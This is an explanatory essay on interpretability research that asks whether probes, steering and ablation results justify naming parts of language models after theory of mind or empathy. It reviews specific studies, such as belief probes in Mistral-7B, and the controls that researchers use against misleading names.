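# Can Parts of a Neural Network Be Identified with Psychological Capacities such as Theory of Mind or Empathy?

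## What is claimed when part of a network is called a theory-of-mind or empathy component?

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers in the network to improve its predictions, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network computes. This work is called interpretability, and some of it now concerns social abilities. Researchers train classifiers on a model's internal activity, or change that activity while the model runs, and name what they find after human capacities such as theory of mind and empathy. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. Empathy is roughly the ability to understand and share what another person feels. Critics doubt that the evidence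 supports these names, and part of the difficulty is that people can use one name to make several quite different claims.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave short stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The story is followed by the statement that the pitcher contains oat milk, which is false, but Noor believes it if she missed the swap. The researchers recorded the activity of each of the model's attention heads (small units that carry information from one word to another) at the end of the text, and trained a simple classifier for each head to predict whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view. For most heads, the classifier did no better than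 guessing, but for a group of heads in the middle of the network, its accuracy passed 80%.

Cautiously stated, the result is that a classifier can predict, from certain heads in Mistral-7B, whether a statement matches a character's belief. Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote that these heads "implicitly encode the belief status of other agents", and took the result to indicate that the model internally represents beliefs, including its own. They also discuss an ability to simulate theory of mind, but warn against taking the study as evidence of consciousness. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) has almost the same phrase about encoding for LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes in video as well as text. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues restate the 2024 finding more strongly still, writing that models "can appreciate" another's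 belief, though the experiment behind the claim is the same.

At least five claims hide in these sentences:

1. The property is decodable. A classifier can predict from the heads' activity whether the statement fits Noor's belief.
2. The model uses it. What those heads carry helps to determine the model's answers about Noor.
3. The component serves this capacity and not others. The heads matter for beliefs, and do not matter just as much for any question about any story.
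4. The component plays a known part in an algorithm. Researchers can set out the steps that lead from the story to the answer, and can point to the step that the heads carry out.
5. The algorithm amounts to the human capacity. A system that goes through those steps has theory of mind, or some part of it, in the sense in which people have it.

Evidence for one claim on the list does not count as evidence for the next. The claims are not strictly ordered, though, since someone could work out the full algorithm and find that the component also serves many other purposes.

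### Networks, probes and interventions

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers; Mistral-7B has 32. In each layer, attention heads (32 in this model) bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a further block of units transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are its activations. They change with the text, whereas the weights are fixed by training. A "component" in a study may be a unit, a head, a layer, a set of weights, or a direction, which is a line through the space of activations along which some property seems to vary. A direction usually involves many units, so it is a "part" of the network only in a rather abstract sense.

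The classifier in the Noor experiment is a probe. If *x* is the list of numbers from one head, the probe computes σ(*x*·*w* + *b*): it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is "true". The researchers fit *w* and *b* to their own labels and do not change the model. A high score on new stories therefore means that the numbers contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. It does not show whether later parts of the model extract it. Some high scores are also stronger evidence than others, so careful studies run controls. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models and found that shuffling the labels reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, as it should. It also found that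 small changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning could lower the accuracy for characters' beliefs.

To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene and see how the output changes. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), add a direction to the activations while the model runs (steering), or replace activations from one text with those from another (activation patching). Zhu and colleagues steered the attention heads they had identified along a direction that represented "true for Noor, false in fact". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on stories where Noor had seen the swap fell from 95% to 85%. Steering along a random direction had no effect and, oddly, neither did steering along the direction for Noor's belief alone. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy also rose considerably, but the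 share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. That looks more like a change in which answer the model tends to give than an improvement in tracking beliefs.

A model may not use information at the place where a probe can decode it perfectly. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the colour word, a probe could tell whether the colour belonged to the belief or to the reality with an accuracy of 1.000, in layers 1 to 28 of the model they probed. They then searched the same position for the small set of directions that controls the model's answer. Directions fitted to questions about Anna's belief moved the answers about the real cup almost as strongly as the answers about her belief. They found what decides between belief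 and reality elsewhere, at the end of the question. A researcher with only the probe could easily have labelled the colour word as the place where the model separates belief from reality.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm in which the model binds each character to an object and its state, then retrieves the combination when a question requires it. This is a claim of the fourth kind and leaves the fifth open. Steele and colleagues also leave the fifth open, explicitly taking no position on whether the structure they found counts as belief.

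### Constructs and the tasks that stand in for them

Psychologists call capacities such as theory of mind and empathy constructs because researchers don't observe them directly but infer them from several kinds of observation. Working memory is another example. A psychologist may test it by reading out digits and counting how many a person can repeat, but someone who notices that the digits form a well-known date will score higher without having more working memory. The digit test is an operationalisation, a particular task that stands in for the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the construct it is named after.

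A probe is trained on a narrower task than the capacity it is said to detect. The Noor probes learned to predict a yes-or-no label for a sentence, in stories that all follow one template, in which a character wants something, the world changes, and the character either notices or does not. "Belief status in stories of this form" fully describes the result. Calling it "theory of mind" claims much more, and requires reasons from outside the experiment to think that the stories are a fair sample of the capacity.

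### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 paper *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable, and because assuming them allows predictions about behaviour. Their evidence came from a chimpanzee named Sarah, who watched films of a person struggling with a problem and then chose a photograph that showed the solution.

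The best-known test since then is the false-belief task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) has a compact version for language models. Tom drops his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia moves them to a desk drawer. Where will Tom look first? The right answer is the bowl, but anyone who considers only where the keys are will pick the drawer. The test is useful because people believe what is true in most everyday situations, so a system that ignored beliefs would still predict their behavior well in those situations.

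A correct answer requires an idea of Tom's mind, but it also requires keeping an outdated picture of the world separate from the current one. The false-photograph control tests the second requirement without the first. It is named after experiments in which someone photographs a scene and then rearranges it, and participants are asked what the photograph shows. In the version for language models, a bus schedule was printed last month, and yesterday the transit agency moved Route 9 to an hour later. The model is asked whether Route 9 departs earlier or later on the printed schedule. The correct answer is earlier, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A component that responds to both Tom's keys and the schedule deals with outdated representations in general, so it would be a mistake to call it a theory-of-mind component.

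One control is not enough, because the two stories also differ in other ways, and only the first has people in it. The study therefore also uses descriptions of a person's appearance, such as Nora's yellow raincoat and black rubber boots, which mention someone without requiring any inference about her mind.

Beliefs are only one part of theory of mind. ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), a scheme that developmental psychologists drew up from a review of existing tests, has seven parts: beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge, percepts, emotions, and the understanding of non-literal communication such as irony or a white lie. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, builds on this scheme. Researchers have not settled whether the seven belong together. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott,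 2026) notes that even among humans, the false-belief task agrees poorly with other measures of theory of mind and has limited power to predict anything else. Some researchers have concluded that theory of mind may not be one coherent thing. If they are right, a search for *the* theory-of-mind component has no single target in either a network or a brain.

### Empathy

The term "empathy" also covers several different things. In 1983 the psychologist Mark Davis argued for measuring them separately, using a questionnaire with four scales. Perspective taking is the tendency to adopt other people's points of view. Fantasy is the tendency to get caught up in the feelings of characters in books and films. Empathic concern is warmth and sympathy towards people in difficulty, and personal distress is one's own unease at their trouble. A person can score high on one scale and low on another. For example,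 a negotiator may read an opponent's anxiety precisely and feel nothing about it, and a bystander at an accident may be too upset to help.

Later work commonly reduces this to two kinds. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels or thinks, and it overlaps with theory of mind, particularly with the part of ATOMS that concerns emotions. Affective empathy means responding to another's feeling with a corresponding feeling of one's own. The difference matters for language models because a test can check whether a model names the right emotion for a character in a story, but when a model writes that it is so sorry to hear of someone's loss, a study of that text measures only the expression of empathy. A direction that makes such sentences more frequent might be an "empathy direction" only in the sense that it increases expressions of empathy.

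### Why researchers looked inside

One reason to search a model's activations for these capacities is that behavioural tests have not settled whether models have them. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models of the GPT family solved standard false-belief tasks at rates comparable to those of young children, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language. Within weeks Tomer Ullman published altered versions of the tasks. One used a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", which a person who had read only the label would normally expect to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that a person looking at it would see the popcorn, but the model still predicted a belief in chocolate. Ullman and others took this as a sign that the models had learned little more than the usual form of the puzzle.

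The argument has continued with newer models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 192 short passages. They compared the probabilities each model gave to an object's old and new locations, depending on whether a character had seen the object being moved. Fourteen models responded to what the character knew. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, not far above chance, while human participants reached 82.7%.

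Rivière and colleagues found that one of the best performers, OLMo 2 13B, was fragile. After the main phase of pretraining, it beat chance on false-belief passages only if the last sentence contained a verb such as "thinks". When the sentence instead described the character looking for the object, the model did worse than chance, although later training improved this considerably. They also asked about the other character, who had moved the object and so always knows where it is. The model's answers about this character still shifted with what the first one knew, a mistake that a reader who had understood the scene would not make.

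Trott and colleagues left out the closed frontier models, which score higher. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors when Steele and colleagues asked what an observer believes after seeing only one of two people paint a cup. Van Duijn and colleagues report that frontier models now match humans on many theory-of-mind tests but remain brittle. They also distinguish literal theory of mind, answering such questions correctly, from functional theory of mind, acting on the answers when dealing with someone.

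Higher scores do not end the dispute, since a model can reach a right answer in more than one way. *OmniToM* points out that on question-and-answer tests in general, a model may answer correctly without tracking what each person in the story believes. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Mistral-7B failed two thirds of its false-belief questions, even though some of its heads carried the relevant information. Both ambiguities are good reasons to look inside a model, but they do not make it easier to name what is found there.

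In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott warned against such names, complaining that colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these "wishful mnemonics" because programmers name a routine for what they hope it will do, and everyone who reads the program, especially its author, then assumes the routine does it. His remedy was to rename the routine G0034 and see whether anybody could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

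McDermott was writing about people who chose a name before the program did anything. Interpretability researchers have better grounds for their names because they measure something about a component before naming it. But the name usually comes from the dataset, which somebody had titled "belief" or "empathy" before anyone trained a probe on it.

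## What does a successful probe show?

If a probe succeeds, the network's activations differ between texts with one label and texts with the other. This doesn't show which difference between the texts the probe is detecting, or whether the network uses that difference.

### Training and testing a probe

In the experiment with Noor and the oat milk, Zhu and colleagues gave each pair of a story and a statement two labels, one for whether the statement fits Noor's belief and one for whether it is true in the story. They ran the pairs through Mistral-7B without asking it anything, and saved 128 numbers for each of its 1,024 attention heads.

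The probe for one head turns its numbers, *x*, into a probability *p*:

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a head had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights *w* were 1.5 and 0.5, with *b* = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives the label "true" a probability of 82%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible over all *N* training examples:

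*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The example above adds 0.20 to the sum if the label is "true" and 1.70 if it is "false", so confident mistakes add the most.

The researchers then freeze the probe, apply it to stories it was not trained on, and count how often *p* falls on the right side of 0.5. If half the labels are "true", guessing scores 50%. The weights *w* also define the direction in activation space along which the probe's output changes fastest. Researchers add this direction to the model's activations when they steer with a probe.

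High accuracy on new stories means that the probe hasn't just memorised the old ones. But, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also points out, it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Nothing in the probe's training depends on what the later layers do with *x*, so the probe can succeed even if they don't use the information, just as someone could sort an office's incoming mail by city from the postmarks even if nobody in the office looks at them.

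### When one word is enough

As a made-up example, suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish 500 false-belief stories from 500 true-belief stories. Characters usually miss a change because they have gone away, so the word "away" appears in 450 of the false-belief stories but only 50 of the true-belief stories. A probe that responds only to this word would classify 450 stories of each kind correctly, an accuracy of 90%.

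Testing the probe on new stories from the same collection doesn't reveal that it relies on the word "away", because the word is distributed in the same way there and the probe scores 90% again. Its score falls to 50% on stories where the word is equally common in both kinds of story, and to 10% where the pattern is reversed. This probe can succeed without the model representing anyone's beliefs, because the model only has to keep track of which words it has read, as every language model does.

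### Three controls

Researchers have developed several controls for probes, each of which detects a different error. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang were concerned that a probe with many adjustable weights might learn a task by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict it, which a probe can only do by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its selectivity is 2 points, and the 97% is poor evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. The "away" probe would do well on an equivalent test even though it responds to only one word. If the stories were labelled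 at random, it would score about 50% on new ones, for a selectivity of 40 points.

Another control removes the decoded information and measures whether the model's predictions get worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe and then deleted its direction from the activations. If *u* is *w* scaled to length one, the edited activation is *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*, which has no component along *u*. They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted that direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could decode the property. Then they ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. How easily a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt the model's predictions. This control tests whether the model uses the decoded information, but not whether the probe's label describes that information correctly. If deleting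 the "away" direction made a model worse at false-belief questions, the model might have been using information about beliefs or just the presence of the word "away".

The "away" probe would fail on new kinds of input, and the best-known real failure of this sort concerns truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers on a model's hidden layers to separate true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe that had learned from sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" should also classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as false, but the probes failed to generalise in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels and looks for a direction that assigns a sentence and its negation probabilities that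 add up to one. They pointed out that truth is not the only property that fits this pattern, since whether most people would accept a sentence comes close.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They described the activation for a statement roughly as

*x* ≈ *m* + *tG* + *tsP*

where *m* is an average, *t* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. *G* is a direction that separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while *P* reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the two apart and learns their sum, *G* + *P*. In negated sentences, however, true and false differ along *G* − *P*. If *G* and *P* are perpendicular and about equally long, the two contributions cancel and the probe is reduced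 to guessing. If *P* is longer, it gets most negated sentences wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence isolates *G*, and the resulting classifier reached 94% accuracy.

So the failure on negated sentences showed that the earlier probes had learned something else as well as truth, not that the models lacked a general representation of it. Other changes to the input matter too. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examined representations of truthfulness on inputs increasingly unlike familiar ones, and concluded that these representations rely on superficial resemblance.

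### What an untrained network can score

The remaining control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead fish, argues that interpretability research should do this routinely. Its opening demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers put 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of positive or negative sentiment. Several directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

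The correlations are less worrying and less instructive than the probe's success, because the researchers tested many directions, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests, and don't expect the correlations to survive a correction. The probe can succeed on a random network because the network preserves information about its input, even though it has learned nothing about film reviews. "Dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different numbers in every layer, and the probe can learn from its training labels which of them goes with a bad review.

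The proposed test compares the trained network with *B* random ones:

*p*-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On a larger set of 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions.

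A third experiment had a more positive result. The researchers used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. For the baseline, they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that the network first assigns to tokens) and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, compared with about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and the last ones were clearly better than their random counterparts. The trained layers had therefore added some geographical information, but researchers who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited those layers with all of it. The paper also warns that a layer that fails to beat the random baseline may well carry the property, even though it hasn't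 been shown to add anything to what was already in the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on the random seed or the particular dataset, or on many uncorrected tests.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a linear probe would if the model stored the information in a non-linear form.
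- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If "away" appeared in every false-belief story and in no others, a probe's accuracy could never tell the word from the belief.
- A mismatch between what the researchers measured and what they claim. The paper's example is a study that reports that a probe can decode a concept, and treats this as evidence that the network computes it.

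The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four. For psychological names, the mismatch matters at least as much, because better statistics won't fix it. A probe accuracy of 97.8% with a narrow margin of error is a precise measurement of decodability, and adding more stories wouldn't change what it measures.

### Probes for characters' beliefs

Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the numbers from the Noor experiment are by now history. The design is still better than that of many later studies, because it blocks the simplest shortcut. Each story has two versions and goes with two statements, which gives four combinations:

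| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" (true) | "The pitcher contains oat milk" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | fits her belief | does not fit |
| Noor does not see the swap | does not fit | fits her belief |

No single word predicts the label. "Not" appears only in the second version of the story, but that version is paired with one statement that fits and one that doesn't. A linear probe given only which words occurred would score 50%, so if a probe on a head does better, the model must already have combined the story with the statement. But a network could produce the same four labels without representing Noor at all, by detecting whether the story ends with a negation and whether the statement describes the pitcher's earlier or later state.

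Over 100 random divisions of the data into training and validation stories, the best head for Noor's belief averaged 78.3% accuracy, and the best head for what was true in the story averaged 97.8%. The ten best heads for Noor's belief were all in layer 10. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish the four combinations, and the best head reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

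They tested statistically whether the top ten heads exceeded 75%, and corrected for ten tests. But these ten were the best of 1,024, and the 100 divisions reshuffle the same stories, so the reported *p*-values overstate the evidence for that threshold. There is little doubt that the best heads do better than guessing. The study doesn't report a random-network baseline, which would have been useful because even random layers can mix the story and the statement to some extent.

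The second label records whether a statement is true in the story. Zhu and colleagues attribute this label to an all-knowing "oracle", and then treat it as the model's own belief. Showing that the model carries information about what is true in a story is a good result, but calling that information the model's belief requires a further argument.

The results on new material support the study's findings. Largely the same heads did well on ToMi, a benchmark with quite different stories, and the two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.86. Steering with the direction from the original stories raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, though its accuracy on all questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. Steering barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (57.5% before and 57.7% after), so it did not simply disrupt the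 model.

The probe could decode Noor's belief, but the direction it found had no effect by itself in the steering experiments. Subtracting the direction for what is true in the story raised false-belief accuracy from 33% to 49% and lowered true-belief accuracy from 95% to 84%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal for reality may drown out the one for Noor's belief. Another possibility is that the model does not use the direction that the probe found.

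Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to more models and found that characters' beliefs were easier to decode in larger models and, more importantly, in fine-tuned ones. They also found that decoding was sensitive to prompt wording, even where the new wording should have helped. This makes it harder to justify calling what the probes decode "belief", because Noor's belief about the milk does not depend on how a researcher phrases the prompt. Their control with shuffled labels doesn't show what the probes had picked up, since the "away" probe would have passed it too.

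In 2026, Steele and colleagues showed how much a shortcut can matter, though they did not repeat these probes. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes. It answered 94% of the questions correctly when the text mentioned only one colour and 28% when the text mentioned two. In the one-colour texts, the model had been copying the only colour available. A probe trained on those texts could have succeeded just as easily. Steele and colleagues therefore used texts with two colours for their own experiments and randomised the colours' order.

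*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extended the method to models that process video. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short animations with accompanying text, in which a yellow triangle and a white triangle move between three rooms. The yellow triangle either leaves its door open and sees the white one change rooms, or closes the door and doesn't. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, and the probes on many heads, from the middle layers to the last, predicted the labels well.

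The problem in this case is that a probe could predict the labels by detecting whether part of the picture was missing. For the false-belief stories, the positive examples used a video from the yellow triangle's point of view, with everything beyond the closed door masked, and the negative examples used a video that showed everything. The paper calls the result "perspective separation", which is accurate for the videos, but telling the videos apart doesn't show that the model infers anything different about the triangle.

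The researchers also had only 148 samples for training and validating the probes, and used 37 of them for validation. A probe that guesses has about a 1 in 780 chance of getting at least 28 of 37 right, so among a thousand heads, about one would reach 76% by luck. Luck cannot explain why so many heads did well, but it can affect which ones rank highest, and the researchers chose the heads to steer from the top of this ranking.

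The steering results are hard to interpret. With steering, LLaVA-Next-Video answered both versions correctly in 22.0% of story pairs, up from 0.8%, but guessing would get 25%. For Qwen2-VL, the paper reports 60.4% accuracy on true-belief stories, 97.4% on false-belief stories, and 31.2% of pairs with both right. These figures cannot all come from the same set of answers, because the first two imply that at least 57.8% of pairs had both right. Perhaps the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each score.

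### Forty-five "cognitive actions"

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used probes for a more ambitious purpose, to explain why steering improves theory of mind. Steering raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 32.5% to 46.7% on 1,000 false-belief questions from BigToM, the collection that contains the story about Noor. They then compared the model with and without steering, using 45 probes with names such as *emotion_perception*, *hypothesis_generation* and *questioning*. With steering, the "emotional" probes detected their properties in more layers, and several "analytical" probes detected theirs in fewer. Chulo and Joshi concluded that emotional understanding, rather than analytical reasoning, mediates successful theory of mind in language models.

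The success is doubtful because the model scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers, both before and after steering. The unsteered model scored 32.5%, so it preferred the wrong answer, choosing it about two times in three, usually by answering with what was true instead of what the character believed. Steering weakened this preference, correcting 217 answers but making 75 others wrong, for a net gain of 142.

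The study reports no results on true-belief questions, so we cannot tell whether the model got better at tracking beliefs or only more inclined to answer with the outdated state of the world. False-belief scores can be very misleading by themselves. On GridToM, GPT-4o with video and text answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 6.2% of the matching true-belief questions. Chulo and Joshi also took their steering vector from 752 BigToM examples, and do not say whether these overlap with the 1,000 test questions.

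There is even less evidence that the probes' names are accurate. Chulo and Joshi took 45 terms from psychological and educational frameworks and asked Gemma-3-4B to write 700 short first-person texts illustrating each one. The probe called *emotion_perception* learned to recognise texts that Gemma had written when asked for an example of emotion perception. Nobody checked whether people would describe the texts as examples of emotion perception, or whether the probe responds when a system perceives an emotion rather than reads about one. The probes were also tested on a different kind of text from their training texts, since the stories about Noor and others are in the third person.

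The researchers ended each text with the words "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is" and probed the activations at the last token. At that point, a language model is predicting the next word, and the obvious continuation is the name of a cognitive action. The probes may therefore measure which label Gemma is about to apply to a text. That is reasonable to measure, but the label is a judgement about the text, not a process by which the model arrives at its answer about Noor.

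The changes under steering also don't show that emotional processing caused the improvement. Steering adds a vector *v* to the activations, so in a layer where *v* is added, the sum inside a probe changes from *w*·*x* + *b* to *w*·*x* + *w*·*v* + *b*. The extra term *w*·*v* is the same for every story. If the steering vector points partly in the same direction as the weights of *emotion_perception*, the probe's output rises whatever the story is about and whether or not the answer improves. Steering with random vectors of the same length would have shown how large such shifts usually are. To show that emotional processing mediates the gain, the researchers would have needed to block the change along the "emotional" directions while steering and check whether the gain disappeared.

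The reported effects also vary within the paper. The abstract gives an increase of 2.23 layers for *emotion_perception* and 2.20 for *emotion_valuing*, while the results section gives 1.73 and 0.85. The division into categories is also debatable. The list of 45 actions includes *perspective_taking*, the term closest to theory of mind, and *noticing* among the analytical ones, although *noticing* is labeled emotional in a later caption. Chulo and Joshi say they make no claims about human cognition, but their conclusion about emotional understanding depends on what the actions' names mean, and those names come from theories of human cognition.

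## What do interventions add, and how can they mislead?

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, so researchers use interventions to test this. If removing a head makes a model worse at questions about Noor's belief, the model was using that head for something, but it is harder to find out what for.

Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher who has a model's weights can read every activation, remove one attention head, run the same story again and put the head back. A neurologist studying a stroke patient cannot choose which tissue the stroke destroys, restore it, or repeat the damage in somebody else. Controls on a model also require little more than computing time. When Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed a handful of heads to see what they did, Xu could easily also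 remove ten random sets of the same size from the same layers.

### Removing, steering and swapping

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions about Noor correctly, but only 55% after a researcher sets one head's output to zero. The model needed that head for some of its correct answers, at least with the other components intact.

How researchers remove a head matters. Setting its output to zero may give later layers a value they never normally receive, and accuracy can fall for that reason alone. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output or its output on a different text. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard automated search for the connections that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, needs for a simple task. The search kept 353 connections on average when it replaced the values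 on removed connections with values from another text, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

Steering tests whether pushing a model's activations in some direction is enough to change its output. If it is, researchers can use that direction to control the model, but the activations may never move that way without the intervention.

Activation patching uses two texts that differ in one respect, such as the two versions of Noor's story:

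1. Run the model on the version in which she misses the swap, and save the activations of one head.
2. Run it on the version in which she sees the swap, but replace that head's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "almond milk" towards "oat milk".

This measures mediation, the share of the effect of changing the story that passes through that head. Suppose the model's score for "oat" minus its score for "almond" is −3 when Noor sees the swap and +2 when she doesn't, and the patch raises it from −3 to +1. The head then mediates (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 80% of the effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, connects the method to causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a language model. The heads' shares need not add up to 100%, because patching either of two heads alone can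 be enough to change the answer.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

To test a claim about the steps a network goes through, researchers first write those steps as a small causal model. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops in detail. For Noor's story, the causal model might have one intermediate variable, *V*, which is "yes" if the character saw the change and "no" otherwise. The answer is the current state of the world if *V* is "yes" and the earlier state if it is "no". The researchers also specify which of the network's activations they think hold *V*.

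They then copy those activations from a different story into the one in which Noor sees the swap. In the different story, Tom is out running while Mia moves his keys from the bowl to the drawer. In the high-level model, this intervention changes *V* from "yes" to "no", so the answer should change from "almond milk" to "oat milk". If the network answers "the bowl", the researchers have copied Tom's answer instead of *V*. If it still answers "almond milk", they have copied nothing that the network uses here.

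A swap of this kind is an interchange intervention. The high-level model passes the test to the extent that the network's output changes as the model predicts, and the usual measure, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines it, is the proportion of swaps on which the two agree:

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*N*(*bᵢ*; *Z* ← *Z*(*sᵢ*)) = *H*(*bᵢ*; *V* ← *V*(*sᵢ*))]

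IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy. *N* is the network, *H* is the high-level model, *bᵢ* is the text that receives the swapped activations, *sᵢ* is the text they come from, and *Z* is the set of activations that supposedly hold *V*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. At 100%, the high-level model exactly abstracts the network. Below that, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), it abstracts the network approximately, and IIA measures how closely.

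The score depends on which swaps the researchers try. If *V* has the same value in both stories, the predicted answer doesn't change, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success. If half the pairs are like this and the network normally answers correctly, swapping the wrong activations still scores 50%.

A variable may also be spread over many units, in which case researchers can swap only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses training to find the directions whose swaps best produce the predicted outputs.

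### When each of two heads is enough

Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry a signal that Noor missed the swap, and the later layers produce "oat milk" if at least one signal arrives. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, because the other head's signal still arrives. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would make the answer wrong.

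Patching would have found them, because inserting A's signal into the story in which Noor sees the swap is enough to change the answer. If the later layers needed both signals, removing either one would do damage, but patching in just one would not change the answer. Running both tests therefore helps. Removing heads in pairs also helps, but Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and a capacity may have more than one backup.

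Redundancy is common in real models. The best-studied example comes from indirect object identification, a task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed the milk to" with "Mary". GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads that stay mostly inactive until someone removes the first ones. Removing a component can therefore change how the rest of the network works.

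Chen and colleagues singled out three connections in the same model, GPT-2. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or above, so anyone who removed them one at a time would have dismissed all three. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing at random between the two names. The three connections lie on a single path from the input through the first layer to a head in layer 10 and on to the output, so they aren't simple substitutes for one another.

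### A pathway the model does not normally use

The opposite error is to find a representation where the model has none in use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction, *v*. If *v* has length one, patching it from text A into text B gives

*x*_B + (*v*·*x*_A − *v*·*x*_B)*v*

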